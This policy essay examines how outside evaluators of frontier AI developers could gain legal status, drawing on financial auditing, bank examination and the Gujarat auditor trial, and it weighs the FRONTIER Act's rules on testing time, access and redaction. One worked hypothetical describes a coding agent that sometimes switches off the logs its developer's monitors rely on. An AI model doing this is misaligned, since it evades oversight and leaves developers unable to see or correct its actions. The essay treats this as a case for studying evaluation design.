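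CIPSEA would suit an outside scientist studying a question such as how often AI agents misbehave across the industry, but it would be a very poor fit for an evaluator with an urgent warning. An agency or its agent can't use the protected data for regulation or law enforcement against the company that supplied it, so a researcher who discovered that one company was in serious danger could not name it to a regulator without its consent. Companies supply candid data partly because of this restriction, so a legislator who removed it could not expect the same candour.

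| | Company auditor | Bank examiner | Skilled person | CIPSEA agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Company's audit committee | Regulator | Regulator, or firm with its approval | Statistical agency |
| Who pays | Company | Banks, through compulsory charges | Firm | Usually the researcher's employer or a grant |
| Access | Whatever the auditor needs to sign its opinion | All the bank's affairs | Whatever the review needs | Approved data for an approved project |
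| Main penalty for a leak | Professional discipline or a lawsuit | Up to one year in prison | Up to two years if the regulator instructed them | Up to five years in prison |
| Who hears of a serious problem | Audit committee and board, then the SEC | Regulator | Regulator | No regulator, if the data identify the company |
| What the public sees | Audit opinion | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, or a summary | Statistical results |

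### A randomised trial in Gujarat

These statuses differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of changing how an examiner is chosen or paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues came much closer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports an experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Plants told the researchers that they could buy a report for less than it cost to take the readings, even though the system's safeguards look strict. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate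 for a false report.

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, compared with the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying on average.
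- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. The median repeat visit came ten days after the auditor's.
- In 2010, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at some plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

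| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with repeat checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and repeat readings (all pollutants) | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |

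Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The reduction was concentrated among the worst polluters, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits,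 so plants only slightly above them had less reason to change.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Random assignment probably mattered too, since a plant that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The trial is still the best evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its examiner.

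### What happened to American audits

The evidence on PCAOB inspections is weaker but mostly favourable. Some governments refused to let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, which gave Phillip Lamoreaux a comparison group for a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways that affected these results.

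Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, as one would expect if investors trusted the accounts more. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not seem to use the board's reports to choose better auditors. Both findings may be right, because inspections can improve audits even if the public reports, which leave out much of the criticism, don't help anyone compare audit firms.

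Inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These made up 46% of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Auditors' duty to report illegal acts has produced very few reports. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports under section 10A between the start of 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. Only six came in the first four years. In its most recent fiscal year at the time of the review, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases, of which 23%, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing.

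Accountants' main professional body attributed the low number of reports to managers or directors usually acting once an auditor warns them, which leaves the auditor nothing to report. But the duty applies only after the auditor concludes that the company failed to act, and an auditor who reaches that conclusion risks losing a paying client. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and in five of them the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years.

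The few reports were useful. GAO found that the SEC had investigated all 29. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem. The reports are not public, so investors don't benefit directly.

### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had unusually good access, with staff working year-round at Enron's headquarters, much as METR's team now works at Anthropic. But in 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and after an Andersen accounting expert objected to some of Enron's methods and Enron complained, Andersen took the expert off Enron matters. Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated several years of profits, and filed for bankruptcy the next month. By then, auditors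 had had a duty to report illegal acts for more than five years. Sarbanes–Oxley therefore concentrated on who appoints auditors, what else they may sell and who inspects them.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. German law had given its auditor, EY, a right to the company's records and a duty of secrecy. EY had approved the accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY went more than three years without directly asking a bank in Singapore whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from the company and a trustee. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

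The financial regulator did no better than the auditor. When journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) accused Wirecard of fraud, the regulator temporarily banned short selling of the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of the accusers, including journalists. These outsiders had no official status, yet they found what the statutory auditor missed. A law that gave recognised evaluators access to AI models but made it riskier for anyone else to test them could similarly deter outsiders from finding problems that the recognised evaluators miss.

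Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. They had legal authority, technical skill and excellent access, but they still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

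The FAA also lacked information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. Congress had already responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees who do this work and by penalising managers who interfere with them, but Boeing still pays these employees. Few people outside an aircraft manufacturer know its designs well enough to replace them entirely, and the same is true of frontier AI developers and their models.

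### What carries over to AI testing

Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but these safeguards did not produce honest reports while plants could shop for auditors. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 rely on similar safeguards and let developers choose and pay the auditor. AI evaluators are probably more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, since several have published criticism of companies they depend on, but that may change as new demand for audits brings more firms into the market.

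Central funding and appointment by a regulator would address this directly. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or biological risks. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. A draw between two evaluators would achieve little if one of them already worked for the developer. A regulator could at least choose the evaluator, as British regulators can with skilled persons.

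Strict entry rules could further shrink the pool of AI evaluators. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the US after Sarbanes–Oxley. Those firms did worse work on average, so investors may have been better off without them. AI has no comparable surplus of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and an AI counterpart of the PCAOB to hold them to account, but those goals will conflict at first.

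Repeat checks work only when two competent people should get about the same answer. Engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, and a legal limit defined which readings were too high. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so a different figure from a second evaluator would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the checker would be even worse, because it would discourage new methods in a field that badly needs them.

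Repeat checks would work better on factual claims about a company's conduct. A second evaluator can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and whether a known jailbreak still works on the released version. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. If a law required an opinion at that level today, auditors would either refuse to give one or give one that created false confidence.

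Someone also has to act on a report. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator punished heavy polluters. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. AI developers face few comparable consequences. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can make sure a developer makes an informed decision, according to 凤凰网科技. Copying Section 10A word for word would not help much because, like the federal trade-secret immunity, it applies only to violations of law.

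The rules on secrecy would be the easiest to copy, because they don't depend on settled test methods. Criminal penalties for leaks might persuade developers to show evaluators more, and a guarantee that sharing legal advice would not waive privilege would remove one obstacle. But bank examiners and skilled persons get access on the condition that they don't tell the public what they find, whereas METR was at least able to publish its conclusions about Anthropic in November, despite the redactions. A statute modelled on bank supervision would probably give a regulator more of the evidence while reducing what the public learns.

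## What a statute could change in testing time, access and publication

To justify giving AI evaluators a legal status like that of auditors or bank examiners, a legislator would have to show that contracts leave important gaps and that a statute could fill them at a reasonable cost.

Congress already has a detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to two House committees. Later that month,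 OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Why contracts may fall short

No contract can cover everything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who decides what the contract leaves open, and that the asset's owner usually does. In AI testing, the developer owns the model, the computers and often the evaluator's workspace. Evaluators look for problems that nobody has foreseen, so their contracts leave more open than most. If a contract grants access to one monitoring system and the evidence turns out to be in another, the developer decides whether to grant access to that one.

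An evaluator that needs future access has a reason to soften a harsh report whenever the report's expected cost exceeds the benefit of being frank. If the evaluator values that access at *V* and the report would raise its chance of losing it by *p*, the expected cost is *p* × *V*. For example, if *V* is $5 million and *p* is 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $500,000.

Evaluators differ a lot in how much they would lose if developers cut ties with them. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A statutory right of access would lower *p* for evaluators in a weaker position, and central funding would lower *V* for those that depend on developers' fees.

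If a test misses a dangerous flaw, much of the harm may fall on people outside the contract, so the developer and evaluator will tend to agree on less testing than the public would want. Customers waiting for a useful model aren't part of the contract either, but the developer has a reason to represent their interests because it loses sales while they wait.

Market pressure could solve much of this without a statute if silence had only one explanation. Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers treat silence as bad news, the seller with the best results will disclose them, then the seller with the next best, until only the worst stay silent. By this reasoning, a developer that turned METR away would look as if it had something to hide. But when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in November, readers couldn't tell to what extent it was protecting a trade secret or avoiding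 awkward questions.

### What contracts do well

Contracts can put evaluators to work much faster than a statute could. Anthropic had METR's staff working about a month after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed four evaluators in about two months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an evaluator after the department licensed the first one with spare capacity. Even if everyone met the deadlines, the first compulsory assessment might begin 18 months after the bill became law.

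The parties can also fit a contract to the job. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers use outsiders to design custom assessments in specialised fields and to add capacity during intensive testing. A developer might want three biologists to spend two weeks checking one experiment. If the law treated this as a formal audit, with a licence, a certificate and a report to the federal government, the developer might not hire them.

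Trust is harder to measure, but it probably matters. The law professor Stewart Macaulay found in 1963 that manufacturers in Wisconsin often settled disputes without looking at their contracts, because they wanted to keep doing business together. An evaluator on good terms with a developer's engineers will hear things that the access clause doesn't cover.

Contracts can also improve quickly. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's analysis without any law requiring it to. A statutory minimum might slow such progress if developers that now offer more came to treat the minimum as sufficient.

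### A minimum testing window

METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and AISI never got to test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A statute could require a developer to give a qualified evaluator at least 20 business days with a near-final checkpoint before a major release. If the developer changed the model or its safeguards because of a finding, the evaluator would get five more days to test the change. A developer fixing a danger in a model already on sale could release the fix at once and have it tested afterwards.

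The retest would probably be more useful than the longer first window, because the evaluator could check whether the repair worked. Neither would solve problems that don't come from a lack of testing time, such as METR's shortage of long tasks.

Requiring more time for outside testing would delay releases. Apollo assessed eight OpenAI models in just over a year, or about one every seven weeks, so four weeks of testing for each would have taken up more than half that period. Running outside tests alongside the developer's own final checks would shorten the delay, and the law could exempt minor updates.

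A developer could meet the deadline and still waste the evaluator's time. It could hand over a checkpoint that it planned to retrain, cap the number of prompts per hour, or take a week to answer each question. It could also call a launch a "preview", or split a large upgrade into several small ones. A better clause would start the testing period only when the developer certified that the checkpoint was close to final, and pause it while reasonable requests went unanswered.

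Both sides would need dated records of what the evaluator asked for and when it arrived. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification.

The bill's verification rules set no minimum testing period. Instead, the evaluator would work with the developer continuously and have to report at least every six months, with an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. This schedule suits subjects that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. But a developer could launch a model two months after one report and four months before the next, when the evaluator had barely begun to test it. The government could order an extra assessment after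 a major change, but the developer wouldn't have to postpone the launch until the evaluator finished.

### Access equal to that of internal risk staff

A statute could give the evaluator the same access as the developer's own risk staff, with a short list of exceptions. METR has roughly this access at Anthropic by contract. The rule is easy to check, because if someone on the risk team can open a database, the evaluator should be able to open it too. With this access, Apollo would not have had to rely on contacts OpenAI had approved in advance.

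The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to provide staff, systems, records and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, without redactions and in good time. This could cover more than equal access does, such as a model's architecture, but each request could lead to a dispute over what is reasonably necessary.

Equal access has a worse weakness, because a developer could comply by withholding information from its own risk staff, which would make its models less safe as well as harder to check. It could also move sensitive discussions from documents to phone calls, or send awkward reports through its lawyers and claim privilege. Legislators could reduce the incentive to withhold information from staff by combining the two tests, so that the evaluator gets whichever access is broader. The use of phone calls and privilege is harder to prevent, though interviews with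 staff would help.

Deeper access takes money and staff time, and it exposes valuable secrets to more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, where a few people see confidential material and stay out of decisions in which seeing it would create a conflict of interest. They also want test environments that hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, so that the developer can't train a model to pass.

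A developer will sometimes refuse access anyway. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, with arbitration if the two sides disagree, which has the advantage of not needing a court.

The FRONTIER Act would require the evaluator to describe any material limit on its access, and would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Only the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek these fines. A single ten-day refusal of access could lead to a fine of up to $10 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for coverage under these rules. Some developers might accept that fine to protect an important launch.

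### Redactions that an outsider can overrule

Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of its redaction categories. A statute could instead set a closed list of grounds for redaction and send disputes to someone outside the company. It could also bar redaction of a few statements, including the evaluator's conclusions and its account of what access it had and whether the missing material affected its judgement. The full report would go to a regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit what the regulator reads.

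Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted version and explain the redactions. The department could review a disputed redaction within another 30 days, using the full text.

Two details would weaken the scheme. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review, although the evaluator is most likely to know that a redaction misleads readers. The permitted grounds for redaction include the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as the usual trade secrets and security. A developer could use that phrase to remove evidence of how often a monitor fails, which is the sort of evidence Cotra has the best case for publishing.

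If the bill had applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have received the complete evidence. The public might have learned little more than it did, because details of how a company speeds up its research could well count as trade secrets, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Byrne's committee in London would still have had to ask for the information.

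Outside review also has drawbacks. The reviewer must understand the technology well enough to tell a real secret from an embarrassing fact. A secret published by mistake can't be taken back, so disputed passages should stay hidden until the reviewer decides. But this rewards a developer that redacts heavily and waits, because 30 days to publish and 30 more for review add up to about two months, and the developer may have released another model by then. The reviewer could discourage excessive redaction by publishing how often it overruled each developer.

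### What evaluators would owe in return

Developers could reasonably expect a statute to penalise evaluators for leaks. A workable offence would cover deliberate or reckless disclosure of material obtained through statutory access, and would exempt reports to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules contain no such offence, but they let the developer impose confidentiality terms narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. Developers could therefore still use NDAs under the statute, but no longer to keep the evaluator's report from the government.

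The bill would require evaluators to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The developer would still choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial, and the bill sets up no central fund to pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on that company. Other fields consider it too much for a firm to earn 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client, but AI may need a higher limit because it has so few clients.

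The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. A regulator who receives 200 equally worded warnings won't know which to prioritise. It would be fairer to judge whether the evaluator did competent work with the access it had.

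### A serious finding on day eight

Suppose an evaluator has ten working days to test a new coding model, which the developer plans to release on day 15. On day eight, the evaluator finds that the model, when working as an agent, sometimes switches off the logs that the developer's monitors rely on. This happened in four of 600 runs, so the true rate is plausibly between about 0.2% and 1.7%. The evaluator can do 100 runs a day.

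The developer says it can have a fix ready by day 12. If the fix did nothing and the rate stayed at 0.67%, there would be about a 5% chance of 450 clean runs in a row. The evaluator therefore needs four or five days with the repaired model to do enough runs to be reasonably confident that the fix had an effect.

Under a plain NDA, the evaluator reports the problem to the developer and hopes for an extension. A responsible developer might well grant one, since it also wants its monitors to work. But the developer could instead let the access lapse on day 10, announce that it had fixed the problem, and launch on day 15. The evaluator couldn't publish its findings without permission. It could tell its lawyer or an official in confidence if it suspected that the developer had broken the law, for example by making misleading public claims about its monitoring.

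An agreement like Anthropic's with METR would help the investigation a great deal, because the evaluator's staff could search internal records for earlier cases and question the engineers who built the monitor. They could probably stay past day ten and later publish their analysis, subject to redactions. But the published terms would not require the developer to wait for a retest.

Suppose a statute with the clauses above sets a ten-day minimum for a mid-sized upgrade like this one. The five-day retest begins on day 12, when the developer delivers its fix, so the launch moves from day 15 to day 17, and the regulator gets the full report.

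| | Plain NDA | Agreement like Anthropic's with METR | Statute with the clauses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Two more days of outside testing | Internal records and staff | Internal records and staff |
| Testing the fix | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Five days, by right |
| Telling a regulator | In confidence, if the evaluator suspects a violation of law | Published terms don't say | Full report, by duty |
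| Launch | Day 15, unless the developer delays it | Day 15, unless the developer delays it | Day 17 |
| What the public learns | What the developer approves | Conclusions, with redactions the developer decides | Conclusions, with redactions an outsider can overrule |

Under the statute, the developer must allow a retest only if it changes something, so it could keep to day 15 by fixing nothing until after the launch. To discourage this, the law would also have to make the developer disclose that it was launching with an unresolved finding. Most companies would find that disclosure worse than a two-day delay.

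The finding could also be wrong. If the evaluator's own software had caused the missing logs, an NDA would have kept the mistake between the evaluator and the developer. Under the statute, the launch might already have been delayed, and a regulator would have a mistaken report on file.

The FRONTIER Act itself might not have delayed this launch. An evaluator would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the secretary could then suspend the model. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unreliable logs probably wouldn't qualify on their own. The evaluator would file an ordinary report instead, and the developer's written response might not be due until after the launch.

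### Assurance levels, accreditation and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues propose the most developed plan for making outside assessments comparable. Each audit would state one of four assurance levels, so readers would know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The plan's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | Access | What an audit could detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
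| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, training records, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
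| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with level 1 the lowest. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, level 2 for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. A legislature could use the scale to require a level of confidence, leave the choice of tests to auditors, and raise the required level as methods improve.

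The FRONTIER Act would require more than this from the start. Its evaluators would continuously assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and a senior person would have to certify that each report omits nothing material. That looks closest to the third level, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Evaluators would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although there is no accepted way to measure either.

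Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers to raise their quality, with separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, repeat some audits with the same access, and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. A government would approve the standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than a government agency does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

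They would also protect auditors from some lawsuits. A small evaluator might refuse to examine the riskiest models if one mistake could bankrupt it, or if a company might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Their safe harbour would cover only good-faith testing under disclosed rules, by people who handled sensitive information responsibly. It would also stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts for legitimate testing. Developers could promise most of this in their own terms of service without a law.

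At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among auditors' main obstacles. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that laws protecting security research should explicitly cover tests for other problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

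The FRONTIER Act's immunity is broader because it protects evaluators that were merely careless. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. But the immunity is also narrower, because it covers only claims connected with a catastrophe that has happened. It would not clearly protect an evaluator sued by the developer over an accurate report that prevented one, and protection in that situation matters more for honest reporting.

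### Objections to a statute

Developers worry most about delay, especially if foreign rivals don't face the same rules. But delay might hurt careful developers less under a statute than under contracts, because a statute would also slow their competitors. Today, a developer that volunteers 20 days of testing loses ground to one that offers two days. This argument applies only to developers the law can reach, and it is weakest for foreign companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

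The risk of leaks would grow with the number of people who hold secrets, and criminal penalties do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. A full report in a government database may be a more attractive target than one on METR's servers. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive annexes on the developer's premises and keeping only its own conclusions.

Rules may also become outdated. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about the key risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will optimise for any fixed metric, and that standards traditionally change over years while AI changes in months. They propose legislating for durable goals and letting an overseer revise the methods.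 Durable goals work for access and publication, which don't depend much on the technology. A testing period set in days is more likely to need changing, so the regulator should be able to adjust it.

The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill would also block new state requirements on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

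Government capture is a more serious concern after June 2026, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive. The bill would have an under secretary in the same department license evaluators, write their rules and review redactions. An administration could use these powers to favour friendly evaluators or punish an unfriendly developer.

The bill partly protects developers from a repeat of June. Officials would have to give reasons for an emergency order, which would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could get a quick hearing. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, though officials might still restrict one for a different reason, such as export control. Evaluators get less protection, because the verification rules describe no similar hearing for an evaluator that loses its licence, although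 it could presumably go to court. Brundage and colleagues would spread the power more widely by letting several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members, and by filling much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries. The US government might not accept that arrangement for companies it considers vital to national security.

Finally, there may not be enough evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider market for checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A sudden mandate could fill it with firms that can produce certificates but can't test a model. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by starting the clock only when a licensed evaluator has capacity, letting evaluators subcontract specialised work, and having Congress's audit office review the market every year. Funding would also help. The *Position Statement*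 from interface recommends that the EU and its member states build the market through grants and competitions, and Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to work on audits part-time. Neither will produce many experts in scheming or biological risk within a year, so a mandate should probably begin with the few largest developers, as the bill does.

### Constitutional limits in the US

American courts treat trade secrets as property, so a law that forces a developer to reveal them could be a "taking", for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's pesticide data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court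 blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists.

These cases make compulsory publication risky and confidential access much safer, because information shown to a sworn evaluator remains secret. A statute could also give developers advance notice of exactly what would be published, but that may not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat ordinary sales in interstate commerce as a special benefit for which a company must give up property.

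A law that gave evaluators a right to enter a developer's offices could also be challenged as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections, which a law on evaluators could probably use. Giving evaluators remote access instead would avoid much of the problem.

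The Fourth Amendment limits searches of business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker's review of a demand for their guest records before they can be punished for refusing. AI developers would probably get the same right. A developer could then use the review to delay testing until a 20-day window expired, which is another reason to pause the window during disputes.

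Developers might also object on First Amendment grounds to publishing someone else's criticism on their own websites, as the FRONTIER Act would require. A federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish a factual account of tests is easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion on whether a company's models do more good than harm. The law could avoid most of this problem by having the regulator or the evaluator publish the report.

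The Constitution therefore affects how Congress can design a statute more than whether it can pass one. Courts have not yet decided any of these questions for AI evaluators, and a federal mandate for a private organisation to search a company is unusual enough to attract a lawsuit.

### Options short of a full statute

Standard contracts are the easiest alternative. If most evaluators insisted on the same terms, a developer would find it harder to find a lenient evaluator. AEF-1 could provide a starting point, but a developer can still refuse to sign. Legislators could also require every evaluation contract to let the evaluator report to a regulator that can enforce the contract, as British rules do for skilled persons. This would keep much of a contract's flexibility without leaving enforcement to the two parties alone.

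Governments could also require audits before an agency buys frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. Purchasing conditions raise fewer constitutional problems, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. But some developers don't sell to governments, and an agency that badly wants a model may waive its own conditions. A government could also use the contracts to reward companies it likes.

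A third option is a law that only voids gag clauses. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 already does this for customers. A business generally cannot use a standard-form contract to stop them from posting honest reviews, though it can still protect trade secrets. A similar law for evaluators might void any contract term that stops them from publishing their conclusions, describing their access and any redactions, or reporting a serious danger to a named authority. It would need no licensing office or testing deadline, and it wouldn't become outdated when models change.

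Such a law would not entitle evaluators to access, so a developer that feared their conclusions could show them less or stop inviting them. It would change little for METR at Anthropic but matter more for evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level or under OpenAI's standard terms, because they still need approval to publish.

Legislators could discourage cuts to testing time and access by also requiring developers to publish how many days each evaluator had and what it could see. If a developer cut an evaluator's time from 20 days to five after the law passed, the public could see the change. California could add both rules to SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act would probably prevent that if Congress passed it in its present form.
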